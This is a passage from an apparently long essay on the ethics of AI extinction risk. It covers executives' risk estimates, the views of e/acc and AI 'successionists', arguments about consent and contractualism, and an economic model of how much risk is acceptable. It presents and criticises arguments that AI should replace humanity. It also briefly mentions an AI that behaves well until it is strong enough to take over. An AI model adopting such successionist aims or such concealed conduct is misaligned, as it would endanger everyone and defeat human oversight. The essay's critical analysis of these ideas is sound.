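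In 2024 TechRadar listed that estimate as below 0.01%. Axios reported that in September 2026 he called any figure a wild guess, but said doom from AI was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This claim is looser, because if the chance of a nuclear holocaust were 1%, "a lot less likely" could mean 0.1%, ten times his earlier maximum.

Other executives have also moved from denying the danger to making vaguer statements about it. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and said people had built planes first and worked on flight safety afterward. By April 2024 he was saying only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to an existential risk. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that an AI overlord was not something to worry about. Five years later he said AI was "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us, which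 is consistent with a 20% chance of destruction. Jensen Huang told a journalist that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Answering audience questions afterward, he said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, which suggests that he does think AI differs from a microwave. Lovely collected all of these remarks.

The break-even rule is easy for skeptics to satisfy because they set p close to zero. If p is 0.01%, success needs to be worth only 1.0001 times the status quo. That risk still amounts to 820,000 expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, but a moderately useful medical technology could save more lives than that.

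But a skeptic has to be very confident to use such a low number. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the risk is zero and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 10%, the minimum Hubinger gave. Their overall estimate should be 0.5%, or 41 million expected deaths. They could still favor going ahead, but they would be accepting that risk.

### Following the "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless. The *Notes* begin with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more useful energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder. Jezos and bayeslord see life as one such arrangement and evolution as a special case of the same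 process. In their view, intelligence helps living things find resources faster, companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful organisms.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulators can't steer such a chaotic system because they get information late and distorted and use models that are too simple. They also cite their version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, in which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They think heavy regulation suppresses this variety, so they would leave markets to adapt by themselves. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations.

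The *Notes* also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They argue that consciousness will have to move into something other than biology to reach the stars, and they compare human-centered morality to the old belief that the universe revolves around the Earth. They don't call for anybody's death, and only "parts of e/acc", including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists. Many supporters may simply like technology. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduced Verdon's movement to his audience as a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements" and said it could inspire a renaissance in the West.

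Verdon and bayeslord don't explain why anyone should want what the universe favors. In a comment below the *Notes*, a reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Doctors often extend patients' lives by decades, which counts against some supporters' reply that fighting the universe is pointless. Turning energy into entropy doesn't make something worth valuing either, since a forest fire does it very quickly.

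The emphasis on variety also fits badly with human extinction. If one superintelligence displaced every rival, including humans, it would end the competition that the authors think drives progress.

### Sutton, Page and Druggan

The idea of machine successors is much older than e/acc. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Moravec (1991) compared the progress of machines to the evolution of animals. He likened the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought a thousandfold increase in computing power could produce machines that sense and move like reptiles within a decade.

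Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He argued that no government or organization can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

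Patel accepts all four steps, but the last is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if succession is inevitable, it could be terrible, and Sutton agrees that the outcome could be good or bad. He encourages people to welcome succession because he sees it as the fourth great stage of the universe, in which life gives rise to designed beings. In the earlier stages, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, and planets gave rise to life. He says people can choose whether to regard these machines as their offspring or as strangers.

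Sutton has at times gone further. In 2023 he said that AI might drive humans out of existence, and that "we should not resist succession". In a 2015 talk, he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Lovely quotes both remarks in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

More recently, Sutton told The Wall Street Journal that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" (Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). Landymore's headline overstates this answer to a hypothetical question. Sutton also doubts the danger, and in 2025 he called people who warn of doom "out of line" and their concerns overblown. He describes philosophy as a hobby and says he spends his days programming (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control”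 of AI regulation based on fear*).

Accounts of Google co-founder Larry Page's beliefs come from other people. According to Lovely, who cites several independent sources, Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* that Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore repeats that account from the Journal. Tegmark's version is milder, since digital life could arrive without humans dying out.

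Michael Druggan wrote on X that he left Musk's company xAI in 2025 because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". When another user said they would prefer their child to live, Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh." He had also suggested that a future AI might have "10^100 times the moral significance of a human" (reported by TechIssuesToday). He belonged to what he called the "worthy successor" movement. The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella promotes the same idea, and interviewed Sutton for a podcast series about how people should define and create such a successor (Faggella, in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*).

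It is unclear how many people in the industry agree. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Journal that they are few but hold very influential positions.

### The argument for successors

These people don't all reason in the same way, but a careful successionist could argue as follows:

1. A life matters because of the mind that lives it, whatever its species.
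2. A machine could have such a mind, because nothing about minds requires flesh.
3. Machines could be more numerous, longer-lived and more capable than humans, and could settle places where humans can't survive.
4. A future without humans could therefore contain a great deal of value, so human extinction need not be the worst outcome.

Many philosophers would accept the first step, at least if "mind" means a conscious mind. If we met kind and intelligent aliens, few people would say that their suffering didn't matter because they weren't human. The second step is more controversial, but nobody has shown it to be false.

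This conclusion doesn't imply that replacement would be as good as survival, let alone better. Humans and conscious machines might live side by side, and that future would include the value of both. To prefer replacement, a successionist has to argue that humans would hinder the machines. Sutton only supposes this, and Druggan assumes it in posing a choice between a child and a vastly more important AI.

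"Speciesist" is also a misleading accusation. Philosophers use the word for people who ignore an animal's suffering because the animal belongs to another species. Someone can object to the mistreatment of pigs without thinking that pigs should replace humans. People have a claim to go on living because they have plans, attachments and a future to lose, and they would have that claim whatever species they belonged to.

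### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

If the successors weren't conscious, they might fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes, but nobody would enjoy any of it. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this worry. They think consciousness emerges once intelligence reaches a certain scale, and that unconscious "zombies" would lose out in evolution. They give no evidence for either claim. An unconscious machine that did the same work with less energy might outcompete a conscious one.

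Conscious successors could also suffer or be cruel to one another. When Sutton compared AIs to offspring, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Patel wanted to give AI sound values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel doubted it, but said people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

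A 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter raises the opposite worry, that a future guided by something close to current human values would probably miss almost all the value it could have, which is a reason to let AIs decide. It also considers that AIs might discover moral truths so alien that people would hate the results. An AI that had discovered the moral truth could then look as strange to us as one that had made a terrible mistake, and we would have to choose between them before handing over control.

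These doubts affect the break-even rule. The positive value a successionist gives a world of machines is an average over good and bad possibilities. In the earlier example, the status quo was worth 100 and success was worth 125. Suppose a machine world would be worth 200 if its inhabitants were conscious and happy, −200 if they were conscious and miserable, and 0 if they felt nothing.

| Chance that successors are conscious | If conscious, chance that they are happy | Expected value of the machine world | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
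|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 20 | 24% |
| 50% | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 50 | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | −50 | 14% |

A successionist who is optimistic about both questions would accept any risk. One who cares about machine minds but expects most of them to suffer should be more cautious than someone who gives them no value.

Druggan's number makes this kind of calculation useless as a guide, because the answer then depends entirely on extremely remote possibilities. If one AI could matter 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as a person, then a one in 10⁹⁰ chance of creating it would be worth more than the lives of all 8.2 billion people. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong to build AI, because there may be an equally tiny chance that such a being would suffer horribly.

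### Replacement without killing

Machines could take over without killing anyone. In an interview with Dike Blair, Moravec proposed taxing companies run by robots and using the money to lower the retirement age until it reached birth, so that "we will retire the entire human race". People would lose their jobs and probably much of their power. Sutton's "augmented humans" would also be successors, and some of them might be people alive today.

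Sutton has said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An AI that killed everybody would violate that condition. But he begins his argument by observing that nobody can speak for humanity as a whole, so it isn't clear who could accept replacement on everyone's behalf.

At a 2023 event, Sutton argued that AIs might one day deserve to be treated more like citizens than tools. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said the historical record held "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is true only if extermination means a deliberate policy. Humans wiped out the dodo and the great auk through hunting and carelessness, and an AI with other priorities could treat people the same way.

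Even if our successors would be happier than we are, it would be wrong to kill us to make way for them, just as it would be wrong to kill a family so that a happier one could have their house. Most people think they owe the living something that they don't owe to beings who might exist later, and a parent who puts her child first isn't being selfish in any ordinary sense. A successionist can accept this and still think that a peaceful handover centuries from now would not be a tragedy. That version of the argument is much more persuasive, but it is no longer a reason to accept a 20% risk of extinction today.

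Successionism also gives little reason to hurry. Future machines don't exist yet, so their happiness counts only on the impersonal view. On that view, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with the long future that follows. Researchers could use the time to learn whether machines are conscious and how to give them decent values, which would reduce the risk of creating an unworthy successor. Successionists should be especially keen to avoid that. Accelerationists who argue that delay will let people die are relying on the interests of people alive now, who gain nothing from a world of machines that outlives them.

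### Who profits from acceleration

Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Verdon runs one. Sutton works for Keen Technologies, which is trying to build human-like AI. All three could lose money or opportunities if governments slowed the field.

In the a16z essay, Andreessen himself questions the motives of people who warn about AI. He borrows a distinction from the economics of Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He puts people who earn a salary or receive grants for warning about AI among the bootleggers. By that standard, an investor who earns money when AI companies grow is open to the same suspicion. Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer, but he decides that the warnings are so extreme that he will question motives anyway.

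He also tells readers to judge developers who warn about AI by "their actions, not their words", because they keep building it. That was a reasonable challenge in 2023. Since then, Coxon has given up his Anthropic shares and Anthropic has postponed a training run, so at least some of those who warn about AI are willing to make sacrifices over it.

A financial interest is a reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. LeCun doubted the danger when he worked for Meta and still doubts it at his own start-up. An investor who privately expected AI to kill everyone would expect to die too, so most of the optimists probably believe what they say. Money may still affect which arguments they find convincing.

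It explains successionism less well. Customers and shareholders are unlikely to pay more for a product because its makers think AI should replace humans, and Druggan lost his job at an AI company over his posts.

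## The view that no company may take this risk for everyone

Elon Musk said he would board one of his own rockets at odds of 10 to 20%, and few people would claim a right to stop him. Building superintelligence risks everyone else's life too. Many critics say a person may gamble with her own life but not with the lives of people who never agreed to it, however good the odds look to her.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this "a total dereliction of duty", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills 17% of the time, which is within the range Musk has given. Hubinger's minimum of 10% is equivalent to one bullet in ten chambers.

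Russell puts the responsibility on governments because he thinks company leaders are trapped. He believes each of them wants to "disarm" but that investors would fire anyone who did it alone. He says some leaders have told him privately that they want to. The pauses of 2026 suggest that investors will tolerate a delay of some weeks, which is far short of disarming. If Russell is right, appeals to executives' consciences will achieve little, and only governments can stop all the companies together. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, wrote that China and the European Union had taken a harder line on regulation, while India and the United States had mostly left companies alone.

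Bostrom prefers to compare AI to heart surgery, because people who decline the risk will die anyway. But a surgeon needs the patient's permission. If she refuses a bypass that would probably save her, he may not operate, even if he has calculated her life expectancy correctly. Bostrom's figures can show at most that people have good reason to consent to the risk.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström asks his readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. The bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship, and the impatient driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

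Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 doesn't prove that releasing it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of someone who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Most people would say she acted wrongly even if the bridge held.

Häggström sees three differences between Altman and the driver, and thinks they all give Altman more reason for restraint. The passengers know how likely a crash is, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. Far more is at stake with AI, both good and bad. Unlike the driver, Altman hasn't asked the people he would put at risk.

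Not knowing the probability could favor either side, since the true risk from a new model might be far below 1%. Häggström answers that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small. That seems fair, because they create the danger and know the most about their own systems. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them reported that this was very unlikely but recommended further work. The test went ahead anyway. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that more research was needed. The physicists at least believed the chance of disaster was tiny, which Hubinger does not believe about superintelligence.

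Häggström's point about the stakes is weaker. If AI saved eight billion people five minutes each at a 1% risk of extinction, it would be the same bad trade as the taxi ride on a larger scale. But a cure for cancer from AI would be worth far more than five minutes, so the AI gamble could be better than the taxi ride. The larger stakes favor restraint only if extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths. It probably is, because passengers who die in a taxi crash are survived by friends and children, while extinction would leave no survivors.

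The third difference, that nobody asked the people at risk, remains however large the benefits are. Someone who objects on this ground can still accept some risk. Häggström wouldn't object to a traffic maneuver with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. He is less sure about a one-in-a-million chance that an AI model kills everyone. That would mean 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls a lot of corpses for one product, though he doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms is always a reliable guide. He doesn't state his own limit, but he judges that the current risk is far above it, at well over 10 percent.

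### What consent would require

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands what a treatment involves and freely agrees to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a patient today can refuse treatment even when many expert physicians recommend it. Plato, by contrast, thought that sick people should go to a doctor just as those who need governing should go to someone able to govern.

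The same standard is hard to apply to technology. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) compares medicine and technology by their aims and by how much people know about the risks, and also mentions the difference in scale. A doctor typically treats one patient at a time, so a refusal affects mainly the person who refuses. Doctors can also tell a patient how often bypass surgery has killed earlier patients. Nobody has such a figure for superintelligence, so even a willing volunteer could learn only that experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand.

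The bigger problem with requiring everyone's agreement to build superintelligence is scale, since even if 99.9999% of people agreed, the remaining 8,200 could still stop it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that the same rule would let anyone forbid her neighbors to drive in her town or heat their houses with coal. People would block one another until they had "a society of stalemates". Yet by Häggström's account, Hansson also thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because without one people can't opt out. An individual can't avoid the risk from superintelligence the way someone who distrusts airplanes can take the train.

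Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. He wants democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He thinks companies would need this consent even if nobody were going to die, because their success would transform the labor market and the rest of society.

An election would still leave many people without a say. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and children can't vote in any country. Häggström also wants binding international agreements, which would help include people outside the United States. Even a worldwide vote might let 51% of people risk the lives of the other 49%, which people would accept less readily than a majority decision about taxes.

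People would also have more choice if they voted years before a system was finished, when they could still decide between several courses, such as slower development or specialized tools for medicine. If a company asked them to approve a finished system, they could only accept or refuse it, probably while a rival was close to finishing its own.

### Could anyone reasonably refuse?

Since nobody can ask every person on Earth to consent to the risk, some philosophers consider whether each person would have good grounds to object. Contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, takes this approach. Contractualists judge an action by whether the person doing it could justify it to others on grounds that no one could reasonably reject, as Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. They compare people's objections one by one and don't add them up, so a small convenience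 for a million people can't outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to them (ex post). Before any accident, a pedestrian has only a weak objection to cars, because her chance of being killed by one is small and she benefits from ambulances and deliveries. But if a car kills her, her objection is much stronger than any driver's objection to having to walk. The ex post view therefore seems to forbid many valuable activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that the view can survive this problem.

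The ex ante view may be kinder to AI developers than their critics expect. Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence now with a 20% risk of extinction and waiting ten years until the risk is 10%. These are two people's chances of living to see the benefits:

| Person | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old (0.07% yearly chance of dying) | 80% | 89% |
| 80-year-old (6% yearly chance of dying) | 80% | 48% |

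The 20-year-old loses 9 percentage points if developers hurry, and the 80-year-old loses 32 if they wait. If success would give both of them equally long lives, the 80-year-old has the stronger claim. Because contractualists don't add claims together, her claim would prevail even if billions of young people preferred to wait. If the benefits are smaller, the result can reverse, because the 20-year-old could also lose the 60 or so ordinary years he already expects to live.

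*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists would find the consequences of this way of ranking claims very hard to accept, and should judge risks ex post instead. If AI kills everyone, each person has an extremely strong objection, and nobody has gained anything to offset it. But people who die during a delay lose their lives too. The ex post view needs some further principle, such as the distinction between killing someone and failing to save her, to decide between their objections and those of people whom AI would kill.

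*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third approach, in which the strength of an objection is proportional to the objective chance of harm, regardless of what anyone knows. A coin in the air has a real chance of landing heads, but a coin that has landed under a cup is already heads or tails, even if no one knows which. Much of the uncertainty about superintelligence resembles uncertainty about the covered coin. A particular design may already be safe or fatal, and a 20% estimate of the risk may mostly reflect how little its engineers understand. If the design is fatal, everyone has a full-strength objection, however optimistic the developers were. The developers can't act on facts they don't have, but on this view they have a strong reason to find out whether the design is safe before they launch it.

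### The comparison with traffic

Defenders of AI development can reply that societies routinely impose deadly risks without asking anyone. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and factories pollute the air of people who never buy their products. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can still violate someone's rights. Forbidding every risk would make society impossible, but traditional theories of rights offer no principled way to decide which risks to allow. The encyclopedia's entry on risk suggests that people have a right not to be endangered by others, but that other considerations can sometimes override this right, and that the main difficulty is deciding when they do.

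Hansson looks for the answer by trying out five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the previous one:

| You may expose someone to a risk only if | What is wrong with the rule |
|---|---|
| The benefits to anybody outweigh it | You could sacrifice one person for another's gain |
| The benefits to her outweigh it | It would stop almost all traffic and industry |
| She benefits directly, or everyone involved shares the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | It doesn't let people exchange different kinds of risk |
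| It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could bear most of the danger and gain very little |
| That system is also fair to her | Hansson proposes this version, though he says it needs more detail |

Driving passes the final test reasonably well, because a person endangered by other people's cars can usually benefit from cars herself. Advanced AI could also pass if it cured diseases for everyone, but it would fail if the benefits went mostly to shareholders and rich countries. A healthy young person could also object that a slower project would give her most of the benefits with less danger. Hansson's rule requires developers to justify exposing each individual to the risk, so showing that the total benefits exceed the total risks isn't enough.

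The comparison with traffic shows that companies don't always need everyone's individual consent to impose a risk. But everyday risks are tolerable partly because people survive them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of the case for allowing risky activities. An insurer can pay a pedestrian injured by a driver, or her family if she dies, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

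People who survive a failure can also correct the mistakes behind it. Before carmakers introduced air bags widely around 1990, engineers tested them in crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. Air bags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, and engineers made them much safer by studying real accidents. OpenAI hopes to learn in a similar way by releasing each model and fixing the problems that appear. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* likens this to getting as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like. As with Barnett's planes and elevators, the method works only if people survive the first serious failure, and they might not survive a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over.

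Large numbers make ordinary risks more predictable as well. In one of Hansson's examples, a region expects 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Requiring belts will save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson argues that a nuclear war is too extreme to even out like this, and so is human extinction. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 82 million deaths on average, but the actual number would be either zero or 8.2 billion.

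### People who die while others wait

Few of the people who die each day agreed to forgo the treatments that advanced AI might bring. If building AI without everyone's consent is wrong, banning it without that consent might seem just as wrong. This reply is right that no course of action has unanimous support, so a lack of consent can't settle the question by itself.

Most people see a difference between creating a danger and failing to remove one. A patient with incurable cancer may volunteer for an experimental drug that could kill her, but she can't require her neighbors to take it, even if the trial can't go ahead without them. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths may reject this distinction, but would then have to let doctors force treatment on patients whenever it improved their odds of survival.

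Another of Hansson's examples fits the critics' view less well. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix the leak. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1% chance of dying, which means ten deaths on average. Hansson thinks a rational person might still release the gas, because it would be unfair to send one man to almost certain death.

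People with fatal illnesses could say that they are in the repairman's position, and that everyone else should share some risk to save them. But nobody is sending them to their deaths, and a 20% chance of extinction is two hundred times the risk to the factory's neighbors. Their claim is strongest against a permanent ban. It is weaker against a ten-year delay, because most people now alive would live through it, although a patient with only one year left would not.

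### Permission from governments

Citizens rarely consent to risky projects directly. They elect legislatures that set the rules for nuclear power stations and new drugs, so a legislature that lets companies build superintelligence might count as consenting for its voters. If Congress heard the evidence, debated a 10% risk of extinction and voted to allow it, the companies would have a much better answer to their critics, at least within the United States.

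A legislature that passes no law has not decided to accept a risk of extinction. It may be deadlocked, distracted or unaware of the danger. President Trump's refusal to slow AI down has some democratic authority, because voters elected him. But when he argues that "whoever wins AI wins", he isn't asking those voters to accept a chance of extinction, and people in other countries never voted for him.

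Companies also influence the governments whose permission they would rely on. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that, around the start of September 2026, the US government encouraged G20 technology ministers to take a "hands off" approach to AI regulation. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang took part in the gathering. The article quotes Reuters as saying that American goals largely matched the thinking of the biggest AI companies.

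Russell's charge against governments also weakens this defense of the companies. If a guardian lets a stranger gamble with a child's life, the guardian has failed in his duty, but the stranger is still to blame. Likewise, a government that fails to protect its citizens doesn't give companies the right to endanger them.

Some executives admit that they lack a mandate. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune and CBS News both reported that he said in the same interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. In February 2026, he said that power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026).

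In 2016 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people who were "get to decide what happens to me". In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Marcus contrasted this plan with OpenAI's arrangements in May 2024 and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world".

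These remarks concede much of the critics' case. Amodei can fairly say that he has asked for regulation and that only governments can provide it. He can also fall back on the counterfactual argument that anyone unable to stop the race should welcome a careful developer if it really does lower the total risk. But people who prefer a careful developer to a reckless one haven't thereby agreed to bear the risk that either creates.

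### How critics answered the stated odds

Some critics believe the risk of extinction is at least as high as developers estimate. Others think the estimates are wrong or dishonest, but still condemn people who claim to believe them and keep building AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for their book, that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause "extreme alarm" and is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. They think people in Silicon Valley lose sight of this because they so casually swap p(doom) figures, their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

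They also object to giving a single probability of catastrophe. One person may give a high figure because she thinks humanity can't prevent it, and another because she thinks humanity can but won't. They warn that if everyone mistakes the second view for the first, people may give up and let a preventable catastrophe happen. They would prefer several estimates, each based on a different response by society.

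Yudkowsky and Soares quote Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was asked in 2011 for the probability that badly made AI would drive humans extinct within a year or so of reaching roughly human level. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that experts across the field are reporting an emergency, not that such figures are accurate. But all the experts they quote had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so skeptics such as LeCun are missing.

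A 5% risk of extinction doesn't by itself justify a shutdown. Under the break-even rule, a risk-neutral person would accept that risk if success were worth more than 1.05 times the status quo. The case for stopping is stronger when we also consider that most of the people at risk never agreed to it and that waiting might reduce it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled that employees of an American company would say they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had "no interest in stopping", although he doubts that current methods could produce an AI capable of killing everyone. He was responding in September 2026 to Coxon's resignation and to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reported. Newport explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts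 a language model for the next step, carries it out and sends back the result, and he doesn't believe that such agents can become superintelligent by themselves.

In the posts Newport quotes, neither Hubinger nor Marks called AI a weapon, and Marks gave reasons why companies keep building it. Still, Newport can consistently reject their estimate and condemn their conduct, because someone who fires into a crowd with a gun she believes is loaded does wrong even if the gun is empty.

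Hansson thinks it is reasonable to demand more certainty when more is at stake. He imagines checking a revolver and finding no bullets. He would say he knew it was unloaded, until somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. For the same reason, someone who thinks the talk of extinction is exaggerated could still want strong evidence before letting companies proceed.

Because Newport doesn't fear superintelligence, he asks for much less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He wants companies to stop racing to strengthen agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days without supervision. He expects this to cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost nothing in revenue, though he gives no figures. That is plausible for the hacking tools, but long unsupervised runs may be harder to give up, since customers already use agents to negotiate contracts and do market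 research. Newport also welcomed Marcus's call for a boycott of the two companies' consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next.

Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an opinion piece from October 2026, asks whether people inside the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and adds, "Maybe both?" It praises Coxon for leaving and accuses people like Hubinger of "capitalist nihilism" for staying. The article overlooks people who sincerely believe that they make extinction less likely by staying. Nationalization would give American voters more say by putting elected politicians in charge of the laboratories. It would give people in other countries no more say, and a government laboratory could make the same fatal mistake.

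## How risk aversion changes the acceptable risk

The break-even rule, which assumes a risk-neutral person, accepts a 20% chance of extinction if success would be worth more than 1.25 times the status quo. But few people are risk-neutral about their own lives. As Bostrom points out, hardly anyone would agree to a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. They might still refuse even if heads also paid $10,000.

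In June 2015 Sam Altman told a technology conference that "AI will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", though great companies would come first. He did not appear to be joking, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He then immediately announced that he had funded an AI safety venture, which was OpenAI. If he meant "most likely" literally, he put the chance above 50%. At those odds, a risk-neutral person would go ahead only if they valued success at more than twice the status quo, and a risk-averse person would have to value it even more.

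How much risk aversion changes the acceptable risk depends on the form it takes. Some people get less and less out of each additional dollar or year of life, so the value of a prize to them grows more slowly than its size. Others care about the worst outcomes out of proportion to their probability.

### When extra money matters less

An extra $1,000 matters much more to a poor family than to a billionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for someone. It makes people cautious, because losing half their income hurts them more than gaining the same amount would help.

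To put numbers on this, economists often use a function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

Here c is consumption, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of 0. When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, known as log utility.

Raising γ from 1 to 2 puts an upper limit on utility. Suppose an average American's utility today is 6. With a γ of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7. With a γ of 2, the first doubling raises utility to 6.5 and the second to 6.75, and even infinite wealth can't raise it above 7.

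### Jones's planner

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used this function to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. His working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) describes a hypothetical planner who can run an advanced AI for as many years as she likes and then switch it off. An economics journal later published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

Each year of AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximize

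e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate don't affect her choice, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. She should keep the AI running as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. Jones estimates v at about 6 for Americans today. He starts from the usual American value of a life, around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000.

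Now suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Running it for one more year costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings in 10%, so the planner switches it on. As people get richer, their lives become worth more to them relative to further growth. She stops when v reaches g/δ, which is 10. How soon that happens depends on γ:

| Curvature | Consumption when she stops | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
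|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

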